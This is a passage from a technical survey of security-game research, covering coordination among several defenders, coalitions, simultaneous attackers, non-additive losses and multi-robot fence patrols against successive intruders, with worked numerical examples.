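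Their procedure starts from the uncoordinated equilibrium. For each site, a linear program looks for the joint allocation that gives the defenders the highest total payoff, subject to the attacker striking that site and no defender being worse off than at the equilibrium. The authority then uses the best of these allocations. For the two police forces, the attack stays at M and the coverage of every site rises from 0.618 to 0.667. Each force's payoff rises from 1.309 to 1.333, and the attacker's chance of success falls from 38% to 33%. No other allocation could make one defender better off without hurting another.

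To do this, the authority needs to know what each defender fears, and the defenders may lie. Suppose that both police forces now fear an attack on A most. If A is safe, the city police want the attacker to choose B and the harbour police want him to choose M. Either force can keep the attacker away from any one site by guarding it all the time, since the other guard can't fully protect both remaining sites. So in equilibrium the attacker never chooses a site that either force fears most, and an authority that promises everyone at least an equilibrium payoff has to choose between M and B.

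Whether the authority would choose M or B, one force has a reason to lie. If it would choose M, the city police can claim to fear M most. Their report then rules out M, and the harbour police's report rules out A, so the authority must choose B, which the city police wanted. If it would choose B, the harbour police can claim to fear B most and get M.

Gan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever there are at least three sites. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a single voter decides the outcome of a vote if at least three outcomes are possible and no voter can ever gain by lying. An authority that lets one defender decide gets honest reports, but it may leave the others worse off than they would be without the authority.

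The conflict disappears in the special case where the defenders are already at a known equilibrium, every site is partly protected, and each defender's ranking of the sites doesn't depend on coverage. The authority can then keep the attack at its current site and cover that site as well as possible, without asking for anyone's preferences. With the original payoffs, the step from 0.618 to 0.667 is an example.

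Defenders may also ignore an authority that can only give advice. In an example with three defenders and five sites, *a* to *e*, every uncoordinated equilibrium has the attack on *b*. An efficient allocation needs 1.35 guards on average at *d* and *e* together. Two of the defenders would rather see *d* or *e* attacked than *b*, so they would abandon any post there, and the third has only one guard, which is too few. No recommendation in this game can be efficient while also leaving every defender at least as well off as before and giving every defender a reason to follow it. The journal version, *Defense coordination in security games* (2022), gives mechanisms for every combination of these requirements that the impossibility results don't rule out.

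Payments can also reduce the waste. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) considers a coordinator who reimburses part of a defender's loss when an attack succeeds at certain sites. The coordinator chooses which losses to reimburse to encourage each defender to concentrate on particular areas, so that their patrols overlap less.

### Coalitions

Some defenders may be willing to pool their guards only with each other. Mutzari, Gan and Kraus (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, study which groupings are stable. Each coalition acts as one defender and draws its guards' assignments jointly, while different coalitions draw separately. A grouping is stable if no set of defenders can break away, pool their own guards and all end up better off, whatever the remaining defenders do in response. The remaining defenders are assumed to retaliate by joining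 forces to try to ensure that at least one deserter gains nothing.

By this definition, a stable coalition of all the defenders always exists, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one. The algorithm is similar to the one for separate defenders, except that coverage now adds up. The defenders take turns assigning their share of the guards to the sites they fear most, and the attack lands on the last site to be filled. If some defenders leave, the others can keep their guards where they are. The defenders who left can then draw the attacker only to sites they had been guarding themselves, and at least one of them fears an attack there at least as much as one on the original site.

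Stable groupings other than the coalition of all defenders are harder to find. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard even with two defenders, when the only alternative is that they stay apart. Checking whether one particular set of defenders could gain by leaving a given grouping is easy, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added defender. If many defenders have identical payoffs, it is enough to check the combinations of payoff types.

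Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, concede that the threat of revenge may not be credible, since it can hurt those who carry it out. They also examine what happens if the remaining defenders can't cooperate after a split. Their example has four defenders with one guard each and six equally attractive sites in two groups of three. Defenders 1 and 2 get a payoff of at most 1 from an attack on the first group and at least 5 from an attack on the second, and the reverse is true for defenders 3 and 4.

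If defenders 1 and 2 break away and pool their guards, they can cover each site in the first group with probability 2/3. Defenders 3 and 4, drawing separately, can cover each site in the second group with probability at most 0.618. The attacker therefore almost always strikes the second group, which guarantees defenders 1 and 2 a payoff of at least 4 each. Defenders 3 and 4 could do the same. But no arrangement gives all four at least 4, because the attacker would have to strike each group at least 60% of the time. Some pair always has a reason to leave, so no grouping is stable.

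### When the attacker is not perfectly predictable

In the same 2022 paper, Mutzari and colleagues object to how the earlier models handle ties. When several sites are equally attractive to the attacker, each defender plans for an attack on the site that is worst for her, as if the defenders were facing different attackers. A tiny error in estimating the attacker's gains can break the tie and completely change everyone's payoff. Mutzari and colleagues instead assume that the attacker chooses at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with his expected gains. He almost always picks a site that is close to the best for him, but a slightly higher gain doesn't guarantee that he picks a particular site. As a result, a small error in the estimates has only a small effect on the payoffs.

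For attackers who are close enough to perfectly rational, polynomial-time algorithms still find an approximate equilibrium and an approximately stable coalition of all the defenders. Neither result covers games with so many guards that the attacker would almost certainly be caught. These solutions remain approximately valid if the payoffs or the attacker's behaviour differ slightly from the estimates.

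The defenders can also do much better than they could under the pessimistic rule. Suppose the payoffs to the city and harbour police depend only on which site is attacked, not on whether the attack succeeds. An attack on M gives each force 2. An attack on A gives the city police 1 and the harbour police 300, and an attack on B does the reverse. If the forces pool their guards, protect M completely and leave A and B equally exposed, the attacker strikes A and B half the time each, and each force gets about 150 on average. Under the pessimistic rule they would reject this plan, because each force would expect the attack to land on its own site, where it gets only 1.

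*Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) proposes another solution concept for a team whose members have different payoffs and face a single adversary. It lists security games with several defenders among its applications. If the adversary is also a team, this kind of equilibrium may not exist, because a team's best response can conflict with what its individual members want.

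### From guards to routes

None of the models by Gan, Mutzari and their colleagues includes routes. A guard can stand at any site, wherever she was before. A patroller's route restricts which sites she can cover together, and this restriction alone can eliminate the equilibrium. In *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, Song, Ling and Fang (2023) use four districts in a square to show this. One police force divides its effort between the northern and southern rows, and the other between the western and eastern columns. The first force prefers an attack on the north-west or south-east, and the second prefers one on the north-east or south-west.

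If the attack is heading for the north-west, the second force moves to the western column, which pushes the attack to the north-east. The first force then moves to the northern row, which pushes it to the south-east. Next, the second force moves to the eastern column, which pushes it to the south-west, and the first force moves to the southern row, which brings it back to the north-west. Song and colleagues add small differences in coverage so that ties don't interrupt the cycle. Unlike the contest over A and B, this one never settles, because a force can't protect a district it cares about without also protecting its neighbour.

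If two defenders may each leave out part of a schedule, for example by deliberately being less watchful in some districts, an equilibrium always exists and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. On the seven-site line, a patroller who shuttles between sites 1 and 2 can leave out site 2 by staying at site 1. On Lin's perimeter, a patroller has to walk past every point, so she can leave out a stretch only by not looking as she passes.

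In Song and colleagues' model, patrols follow paths through a road network, but the model measures only each district's average protection. Protection affects where an attack happens but never stops it. Attacks have no duration, and the attacker can't wait for a patrol to pass. Two forces that visit a site an hour apart protect it differently from two that arrive together, even if the average number of visits is the same. Forces with separate interests might also compete over timing, each leaving gaps when an attack would hurt the other most. It remains an open question whether such a contest over routes has an equilibrium and how much the defenders would lose in it.

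## Several attackers striking at the same moment

Apart from one small example at the start, the models so far involve a single attack. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2008 attacks in Mumbai hit several places at once, and Korzhyk (2013) cites both in his dissertation, *Security Games*, as the reason to study attackers who act as a group. Suppose that the attackers plan together, choose a set of different sites and strike them all at the same moment. They then act as one player with several strikes, and the defenders again share a single goal. (Attacks spaced out in time, which let each side react to what has already happened, come in later sections.)

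### Two sites and one guard

One guard protects two sites, one worth 2 and the other worth 1, and the defender loses the value of a site if an attack there succeeds. She puts the guard at the richer site with probability *p* and otherwise at the poorer one. A lone attacker expects to gain 2(1 − *p*) at the richer site and *p* at the poorer one. The defender minimizes her average loss by making these equal, so *p* = 2/3 and the loss is 2/3.

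Two attackers strike both sites whatever the guard does. She saves 2 by standing at the richer site and 1 by standing at the poorer one, so she should always stay at the richer site, and the loss is 1.

| Plan | Average loss, one attacker | Average loss, two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the richer site with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Always guard the richer site | 1 | 1 |

The plans for one attacker and for two each do poorly in the other situation. Against one attacker, the defender randomizes so that neither site is an attractive choice. Two attackers can strike both sites and don't have to choose, so spreading the guard around gains the defender nothing.

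More attackers don't always change the defender's best plan. With a third site, also worth 1, the sites are worth 2, 1 and 1. Against one attacker, the defender should guard them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so that an attack on any site gains 0.8 on average. This plan is also best against two attackers, and the expected loss doubles to 1.6.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues give a condition that explains the difference. In equilibrium, a lone attacker strikes the sites with probabilities that leave the defender indifferent about where to put her guard. If none of these probabilities exceeds 1 when multiplied by the number of attackers, the attackers can strike the sites with the multiplied probabilities, and the defender's old plan is still part of an equilibrium. With three sites, the lone attacker's probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which double to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 for two attackers.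 With two sites they are 1/3 and 2/3, and the condition fails because the poorer site's probability doubles to 4/3.

### Two guards and four sites

Now suppose two guards protect four equally valuable sites, A, B, C and D. Under a random-pair plan, they choose one of the six possible pairs of sites with equal probability. Under a coin-toss plan, like the joint draw in the opening section, they go either to A and B or to C and D. Both plans give every site a coverage of 1/2, and a lone attacker succeeds half the time against either. Two attackers who know the plan and choose their sites well get these results:

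| Result for two attackers | Random pair | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success | 5/6 | 1 |
| Chance that both succeed | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Against the random pair, attackers who need only one success fail if the guards stand at the two sites under attack, which happens one time in six. Attackers who need both to succeed win only if the guards stand at the other two sites, which is equally likely. Against the coin toss, the attackers strike A and C if they need one success, and A and B if they need two.

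No plan beats the random pair, whether the attackers need one success or two. The probabilities of the six pairs add up to 1, so at least one pair has a probability of 1/6 or less, and at least one has a probability of 1/6 or more. Attackers who need one success strike the least likely pair. Attackers who need two strike the sites that the most likely pair leaves open.

The same effect occurs on the seven-site line with moving patrollers. Two patrollers can take a random pair of the four posts, or they can split the posts between them and each toss a coin between her own two. Either plan stops a lone attacker half the time. Two attackers who need only one success win with probability 5/6 against the random pair. They always win against the separate coin tosses, because they can strike one site on each of a single patroller's two posts, and she can cover only one of those posts. Attackers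 who need both strikes to succeed should choose sites 1 and 2, which share a post. Both attacks then succeed or both fail, so the attackers win half the time against either plan.

A formula covers all these cases. Let *B*(*i*) be the damage from losing site *i* alone and *B*(*i*, *j*) the damage from losing both *i* and *j*. Let *u*(*i*) be the probability that site *i* has no guard, and *u*(*i*, *j*) the probability that neither site has one. The expected damage from strikes at *i* and *j* is

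*B*(*i*)*u*(*i*) + *B*(*j*)*u*(*j*) + [*B*(*i*, *j*) − *B*(*i*) − *B*(*j*)]*u*(*i*, *j*).

When the damage from the two attacks adds up, the bracket is zero and only the coverage of each site matters. When one success is enough, each *B* is 1 and the bracket is −1. When both attacks must succeed, *B*(*i*) and *B*(*j*) are 0 and the bracket is 1. In the last two cases, it also matters which sites are guarded at the same time. With three attackers, the formula also needs the corresponding probabilities for triples of sites.

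### Guards who keep attackers away

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, studied the case where payoffs add up over the attacked sites but the attackers' gain need not equal the defender's loss. Each side has one payoff for a failed attack at each site and another for a successful one. A second guard at a site adds nothing, and neither does a second attacker, so the attackers always spread out. (Whether attackers should spread out at all is the subject of a search game with a group of hiders, by Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues (2010), in *Disperse or unite?*)

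If there is only one attack and a guard can stand at any site, it doesn't matter much whether the attacker observes the defender's probabilities. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues prove that her best strategy to commit to, the Stackelberg strategy, is then always part of a Nash equilibrium too. This can fail with two attacks, as one of their examples shows. There is one guard and three sites:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
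|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff, attack fails / succeeds | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 | 0 / −3 |
| Attackers' payoff, attack fails / succeeds | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

Any attack on site 1 is disastrous for the defender, and a guard there hardly reduces the harm, so she wants the attackers to go elsewhere.

If two attackers can observe her probabilities, she guards the sites with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Attacking any site then has an expected value of 5/3 to the attackers, and guarding site 1 slightly more sends them to sites 2 and 3. She loses 3 at each with probability 5/6, for an expected total loss of 5.

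If the attackers can't observe the defender's probabilities, this plan is not an equilibrium. When they attack sites 2 and 3, a guard at site 1 prevents nothing, so the defender would rather move the guard. The attackers expect this, and one of them strikes site 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, site 1 is never guarded and always attacked. The guard and the other attacker each choose site 2 or site 3 with equal probability, and the defender's expected loss is 12.5.

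Against a lone attacker, the guard stays at site 1 two thirds of the time, whether or not the attacker can observe her probabilities. The attacker strikes site 1 with probability 3/5, which is often enough to justify guarding it. Two attackers would have to strike it with probability 6/5 to preserve this balance, which is impossible. At least one of the other sites is therefore attacked with probability 1/2 or more, and a guard there saves at least 1.5 on average, compared with at most 1 at site 1.

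To see how common such cases are, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-site games for each combination of settings. When a guard could protect any single site and there was one attack, the Stackelberg strategy was always a Nash strategy, as the theory requires. With two or three attacks, it often was not. They did not settle what a defender should do if she doesn't know whether the attackers are watching, but Korzhyk's dissertation includes an algorithm for games with this kind of uncertainty.

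None of this arises when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, as in the two-site example, because the game is then an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

### Finding a Nash equilibrium

There are more than 10¹⁸ ways to place ten guards among 300 sites, too many to list. Because the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs at each site, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr need only two numbers per site, the probability that it is guarded and the probability that it is attacked. These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium when the attackers strike the sites with the highest expected gain and the guards protect the sites where they help most. A guard's help at a site is the probability of an attack there times the amount that guarding saves.

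Their algorithm starts with no guards, when the attackers simply strike the most rewarding sites. It then adds guards a fraction at a time and adjusts both sides' probabilities so that they stay in equilibrium throughout. Korzhyk works through an example with four sites, three guards and two attackers:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' payoff, attack succeeds | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
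| Attackers' payoff, attack fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount a guard saves the defender | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

Without guards, the attackers strike sites 1 and 2. A guard saves more at site 2, so the algorithm adds guard time there until it reaches 1/3, at which point sites 2 and 3 are both worth 3 to the attackers. Any more guarding of site 2 alone would make site 3 the better target. The algorithm therefore moves some of the attack from site 2 to site 3, until a guard is equally useful at either (0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3). It then adds guard time to both sites together, until site 4 becomes as attractive as they are. It continues in this way, alternating between guards and attacks:

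| Guards so far | Guard probability at sites 1, 2, 3, 4 | Attack probability at sites 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.33 | 0, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1, 0.60, 0.40, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| 1.60 | 0.60, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18, 1 |
| 2.47 | 0.80, 1, 0.67, 0 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 1 |
| 2.97 | 0.80, 1, 0.67, 0.50 | 0.30, 1, 0.10, 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.81, 1, 0.68, 0.52 | 0.30, 1, 0.10, 0.60 |

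A defender with one guard leaves site 1 open even though the attackers are certain to strike it, because her guard would save no more there than at sites 2 and 3. With three guards, she always guards site 2, and the attackers always strike it anyway because even a failed attack there gives them a payoff of 1.

The algorithm is fast because each step ends when some site changes its status, for example from "no attack yet" to "under attack some of the time". Sites move through the statuses in a fixed order and never go back, so there are at most six steps per site. The work in each step is proportional to the number of sites, so the total time grows with the square of that number. On random games with up to 300 sites and up to 70 guards and as many attackers, the program took less than a second.

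Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr show that even if the game has several Nash equilibria, any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attackers, so the defender doesn't need to know which equilibrium the attackers are following. The proof uses the fact that, at every site, either the guard probability or the attack probability is the same in all equilibria. Patrollers who randomize separately have no such guarantee with each other, because two of them can follow different good plans and end up at the same site.

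### Why the Stackelberg strategy is harder to compute

A defender who can commit to her probabilities has to decide which sites she wants the attackers to avoid. With one attacker this is easy, because she can take each site in turn, use a linear program to find her best plan that makes him strike it, and keep the best result. With ten attackers and 100 sites, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten sites to try.

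Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr prove that no shortcut works in general, because the problem contains the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable selection of items into a bag with a weight limit. Suppose there are one guard, three attackers, three valuable sites and three worthless ones. An attack on a valuable site hurts the defender equally whether or not a guard is present, so guarding helps only if it keeps the attackers away. They lose interest in a site, and strike a worthless one instead, once its guard probability reaches a certain level:

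| Site | Guard probability that keeps attackers away | Defender's loss from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 7 |

Protecting site 1 saves the most per unit of guard time, but it leaves only 0.4 of a guard, which is too little for either of the other sites, and the defender loses 14. If she protects sites 2 and 3 instead, she loses only 10. This is a knapsack problem in which the available guard time is the weight limit and each site is an item that she packs whole or leaves out.

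The problem is weakly NP-hard, meaning its difficulty depends on numbers with many digits. Korzhyk mentions an algorithm that is fast for numbers of moderate size when the guard's presence doesn't change the harm from an attack, as is the case here.

### Other games with several attacks

Clanin and Bhattacharya later gave a simpler way to calculate Nash equilibria in *Additive Security Games*. They show that every equilibrium belongs to one of seven types, depending on which sites are certainly, possibly or never guarded and attacked. They give explicit formulas for each type, including the conditions under which it occurs. Checking the types is slower than running the earlier algorithm, taking time proportional to the cube of the number of sites. If attackers gain nothing at guarded sites, only five types remain and the time is proportional to the square of the number of sites.

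In *Catcher-Evader Games*, Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk consider a broader family of games, including those in which the defender doesn't know what kind of attacker she faces. Computing the Stackelberg strategy is again NP-hard, and their algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium performs well in experiments.

Hiding several objects is much like attacking several sites. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) gives an example with ten items, six hiding places and a seeker who can make four inspections. In equilibrium, the seeker always inspects two of the places and never inspects one other place, which holds two items on average.

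Randomizing is less important if the defenders can see the attackers coming. *Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (2026) describes defenders who divide the area around a target into sectors and adjust the boundaries as attackers move. If the attackers come from different directions, each defender faces at most one at a time. If several approach along the same path, one defender intercepts them in order, closest first. *Guarding a Target Area from a Heterogeneous Group of Cooperative Attackers* (2024) derives equilibrium movements for a single defender against a cooperating group, assuming the defender knows each attacker's speed and importance.

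### When the damage doesn't add up

Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, use a network of 20 nodes to show how adding up separate losses can mislead a defender. They measure the value of a network by squaring the number of nodes in each connected part and adding the squares, so the intact network has a value of 400. Losing node 1 or node 2 alone leaves 19 connected nodes and lowers the value by 39. Losing both splits the network into two halves of nine nodes and lowers the value by 238. Nodes 3 and 4 each connect one outlying node to the rest, so losing either lowers the value by 75 and losing both lowers it by 142.

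The defender can protect either nodes 1 and 2 or nodes 3 and 4, and the attackers can strike either pair. If she values each pair by adding the losses from attacks on its two nodes separately, she gets 78 and 150 and protects nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.34. Using the true value of each pair, she should protect nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.63.

| Probability of protecting nodes 1 and 2 | Loss she expects | Actual loss from the attackers' best strike |
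|---|---|---|
| 0.34, from adding up single losses | 51 | 157 |
| 0.63, from the true losses | 89 | 89 |

Clanin and Bhattacharya prove that every game of this kind has exactly one nearest game in which damage adds up. That game could serve as an approximation, but the network example shows how badly an approximation can perform.

Wang and Shroff use a general form of the formula for two strikes. Their program needs only the probabilities for sets of sites that the attackers could strike together, rather than one for every placement of the guards. For 20 sites and two attackers, there are 210 of these, 20 for single sites and 190 for pairs. The difficulty is knowing which combinations of these probabilities the guards can produce. When damage is additive and guards can stand anywhere, they can produce any site coverages between 0 and 1 whose total doesn't exceed the number of guards. Clanin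 and Bhattacharya note that different plans may produce the same coverages. The random pair and the coin toss are an example.

Wang and Shroff prove that, in a zero-sum game with a fixed number of attackers, the defender's optimal strategy is easy to compute if and only if it is easy to find the best placement of guards when each set of sites has a given weight. The placement problem is much like the best-response step for alarm units. If the damage at different sites adds up and guards can stand anywhere, the defender solves it by picking the sites with the largest weights.

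Weights on pairs make the problem much harder. Suppose the sites form a network, and two attackers gain only if they take both ends of a link. A defender with *k* guards can prevent all losses if and only if some *k* sites include at least one end of every link. Deciding whether such a set exists is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Wang and Shroff find that the calculation can still be fast when the network is a tree or has few links.

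Elections are another case where losses don't simply add up, since an attacker who tampers with one gains only if the outcome changes. In *Optimally Protecting Elections* (2016), Yin, Vorobeychik and colleagues study how to defend against such attacks. Finding the best attack against a given defence and finding the best defence against given attacks are both NP-hard. Their program uses a two-sided version of the row generation described for alarm units, and handled problems of realistic size in tests on synthetic and real data.

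## Two successive attacks on a fence patrolled by robots

Attackers who strike one after the other can use the first attack to weaken the defence against the second. A patroller who catches an intruder may have to stay with him, and an accomplice can then strike where she would otherwise have been. The main results on this problem for teams concern robots on a closed fence. They build on an earlier model in which the robots report intruders but never stop to deal with them. (The next section covers diversions that draw a single patroller across a graph.)

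### Robots that turn at random

*Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2011) divides a closed fence into *N* segments, which are the sites of this model. A robot crosses each segment in one time unit, so a segment is shorter on muddy ground than on a road. An attack on a segment takes *t* time units, and any of the *k* robots that crosses the segment during that time detects the attacker. The attacker knows the robots' strategy and sees where they are when he strikes.

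Evenly spaced robots that always go forward have the same weakness as patrollers who leave at equal intervals on Lin's perimeter. Lin's patrollers avoid it by leaving their base at partly random times. The robots here stay on the fence instead, and at each step they go forward with probability *p* or turn around with probability 1 − *p*. A turn takes τ time units, and τ = 1 in the examples below.

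Agmon and colleagues show that the robots should keep equal distances, measured in travel time, and all turn at the same moments. A robot is less likely to reach a distant segment in time than a near one, because it has to cross the segments in between. Widening the gap between two robots therefore never makes any segment in it safer and makes at least one less safe. The gaps add up to *N*, so if one gap is smaller than *N*/*k*, another is larger, and the attacker goes there. The robots have to turn together to keep the gaps equal, because the distance between two neighbours moving in opposite directions changes by two segments per time unit.

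This requires joint randomisation, so the robots need a reliable radio link, or random-number generators that start from the same seed.

The result covers only patrols in which the robots choose their moves at random, with the same probabilities at every step. Agmon and colleagues leave open whether robots that remember their earlier moves could do better.

### Choosing the probability of turning

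An example shows how the choice of *p* works. Suppose the robots are four segments apart, an attack takes three time units, and all the robots face clockwise. Robot A stands at one end of a gap, facing it, and robot B stands at the other end, facing away. The segments in the gap are numbered 1 to 4, starting from A.

| Segment | How a robot can reach it in time | Detection probability | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 |
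|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A goes forward, or turns twice and then goes forward | *p* + (1 − *p*)²*p* | 0.544 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| 2 | A goes forward twice | *p*² | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3 | A goes forward three times, or B turns and goes forward twice | *p*³ + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*² | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 4 | B turns and goes forward once | (1 − *p*)*p* | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The robots neglect segments 2 and 3 if they turn too often, and segment 4 if they turn too rarely. The best choice is *p* = 1/2, and the robots then stop the attacker a quarter of the time at his best segments.

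A program does this counting for a gap of *d* segments. It keeps the two robots still and moves the attacked segment towards one or the other, which is equivalent. The segment's position and direction form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chain has 2*d* + 1 states, two for each position and one for "detected". Running the chain for *t* steps gives the detection probability of each segment as a polynomial in *p*. The best *p* lies either where two of these curves cross or where one of them peaks, so the program checks all such points. Every gap is the same, so the program analyses only one, and its running time grows with the fourth power of *d* regardless of the fence's length.

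Buermann and Zhang, in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling Strategies via Lattice Paths*, later replaced the Markov chain with explicit formulas. The simplest case is a robot that can step either way without turning. To reach a segment *D* steps away, it must make up for every step in the wrong direction. The number of routes with exactly *i* wrong steps that arrive there for the first time at the end is

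*D*/(*D* + 2*i*) × the number of ways to choose *i* steps out of *D* + 2*i*.

Multiplying by the probability of each route and adding up gives the detection probability directly. In the journal version, Buermann and Zhang (2022) report that this saves up to several hours of computing time, which they used to run large simulations. In these, the probability of detecting an attacker was up to 0.4 higher for robots that have to turn before they can reverse than for robots that can step either way. A likely reason is that robots that can step either way spend more of their time going back and forth over the same ground.

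### The shortest attack the robots can catch

In *t* time units, robot A can cross *t* segments of the gap. Robot B has to turn first, so it can cross only *t* − τ. Together they can reach the whole gap only if 2*t* − τ is at least *d*, so an attack must last at least (*d* + τ)/2 time units for them to have a chance of catching it wherever in the gap it occurs. If an attack lasts *d* time units or more, robots that never turn catch every attacker.

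Between these limits the detection probability falls quickly as the gap widens. For attacks of eight time units, Agmon and colleagues calculated that the highest detection probability the robots can guarantee is 0.423 when they are 9 segments apart, 0.05 at 15 apart and zero at 16. If a robot can see *L* segments ahead, the shortest attack it can catch is *L* time units shorter. Spacing the robots evenly is still best when they sometimes fail to notice an intruder.

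An open fence is harder to guard than a closed one. Each robot goes back and forth on its own stretch, so a point near one end may wait almost twice as long for the next visit as it would on a closed fence of the same length. Oshrat, Agmon and Kraus (2020) show in *Adversarial Fence Patrolling* that robots on an open fence do better if their probability of turning, *p*, varies by segment. A robot that uses the same *p* everywhere leaves the ends of its stretch most exposed, at least for the shortest attacks it has any chance of catching. On a stretch of seven segments with attacks of eight time units, varying *p* raises the lowest detection probability from 30.3% to 50%. However, the best values of *p* are then much harder to calculate. For eight segments and attacks of ten time units, standard numerical methods had not returned an answer after nine days, and Oshrat and colleagues used a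 heuristic search instead.

All of these results depend on the simple layout. Ward and colleagues point out that a line or ring makes it possible to plan directly for several patrollers, but that few real areas have either shape.

### The hole left by a busy robot

In Agmon and colleagues' model, robots report an intruder and move on, so a later attacker meets the same patrol as the first. Sless, Agmon and Kraus changed this in a 2014 conference paper, *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, where a robot that detects an intruder stays to hold or examine him, and a second attacker takes advantage. Sless Lin, Agmon and Kraus (2019) worked out the problem more fully in a paper with the same main title.

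Two attackers cooperate, and they win if at least one of them gets in. The second strikes only if a robot catches the first. The patrol then has three phases: *k* robots patrol as before, the remaining *k* − 1 regroup, and these patrol in the same way but farther apart. The earlier work gives the best value of *p* for the first and third phases, so the new question is how the robots should regroup in the second.

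Suppose seven robots guard a fence of 84 segments and an attack takes eight time units. The robots start 12 segments apart. When one of them stops to deal with an intruder, the six others should end up 14 apart. Number the points of the fence from 0, where the busy robot stands:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 | Robot 5 | Robot 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position at the capture | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
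| Move | −5 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
| New position | 7 | 21 | 35 | 49 | 63 | 77 |

The busy robot leaves a gap of 24 segments between robots 6 and 1. To narrow it to 14, each of the two moves five segments towards the other. Every other gap must grow by two segments, so each robot farther from the wide gap moves two segments less than its neighbour. In general, robot *j* moves (*j* − *k*/2)*d*/(*k* − 1) segments, where *d* is the old spacing. The longest move is *d*(*k* − 2)/(2(*k* − 1)), and Sless Lin and colleagues prove that even spacing cannot be restored without some robot moving at least that far.

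The rule alone does not get the busy robot's 24 segments covered fast enough. In the first eight time units, robots 1 and 6 can each cross at most eight of them, so no other robot could reach the eight segments around the captured intruder. The model therefore requires the busy robot to keep watching these eight segments, two fewer with each time unit and none after four. Without this requirement, the second attacker could always get in right next to the first.

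Losing one robot greatly lowers the chance of detection, even after the remaining robots regroup perfectly. Sless Lin and colleagues give the lowest detection probability as 0.15 with seven robots and 0.05 with six. With six, the weakest place is the ninth segment in front of a robot. That robot is too far away to reach it in eight time units, and the next robot ahead reaches it only if it turns at once and then moves forward six times in a row, which has probability (1 − *p*)*p*⁶, at most 0.057. If both attackers strike at the weakest place, and the second waits until the robots have regrouped, the robots catch both less than 1% of the time, whereas they would catch a lone attacker 15% of the time.

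### Why the fastest regrouping is the weakest

Once the robots are 14 apart, they have the best patrol for six, so it seems best to reach that spacing as soon as possible. Each robot would go straight to its new position and wait for the others. This takes six time units, five for the longest move and one for a robot that has to turn first.

An attacker who knows the plan can easily beat it. Robots 3 and 4 start at points 36 and 48 and move one segment away from each other. They wait there until the sixth time unit, when an attack that began at the moment of the capture has only two time units left. In that time they can get back no farther than points 37 and 47. No robot crosses the ten segments in between, so a second attacker who strikes any of them at the moment of the capture is sure to get in.

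Longer and more random routes remove this weakness, but another one remains. Suppose the robots choose their routes at random but always finish regrouping after a fixed time, say 15 time units. The second attacker begins four time units before the regrouping ends. Every robot must be at its new position when the regrouping ends, so it stays within four segments of that position during the first half of the attack. It also stays within four segments during the second half, which lasts only four time units. The new positions are 14 segments apart, so every gap contains six segments that no robot can reach during the attack, whichever routes the robots drew.

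An attack that begins between six and two time units before the regrouping ends is also certain to succeed at some segment. Sless Lin and colleagues prove that such a period exists for every fixed regrouping duration. Making the regrouping longer only moves the period later.

The duration must therefore be random too. If the robots sometimes finish after 15 time units and sometimes much later, the attacker no longer knows when the robots must reach their new positions. Two possible durations are enough to give every segment some protection at every moment, although the best plans use more. The robots must draw the duration jointly, because they must all finish at the same time. Each then draws its own route of that duration separately.

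### When the timing of the second attack is roughly known

The defenders may know something about when the second attack will come, for example that it must happen before sunrise. They can then prepare for this period and ignore what happens afterwards. Sless Lin and colleagues give plans for every such case, all of which a computer can find in polynomial time:

| When the second attack begins | Guaranteed detection probability | Condition in the example |
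|---|---|---|
| At a known moment | 1/2 | Any known moment |
| In a known period that starts late | 1/2 | At least 8 time units after the capture |
| In a known period that starts earlier | 1/3 | At least 4 time units after the capture |
| In a very short known period | 1/3 | One of two consecutive time units |
| In any other known period | *t*(*k* − 1)/(2*kd*), never below 1/4 | All other periods, 0.286 |

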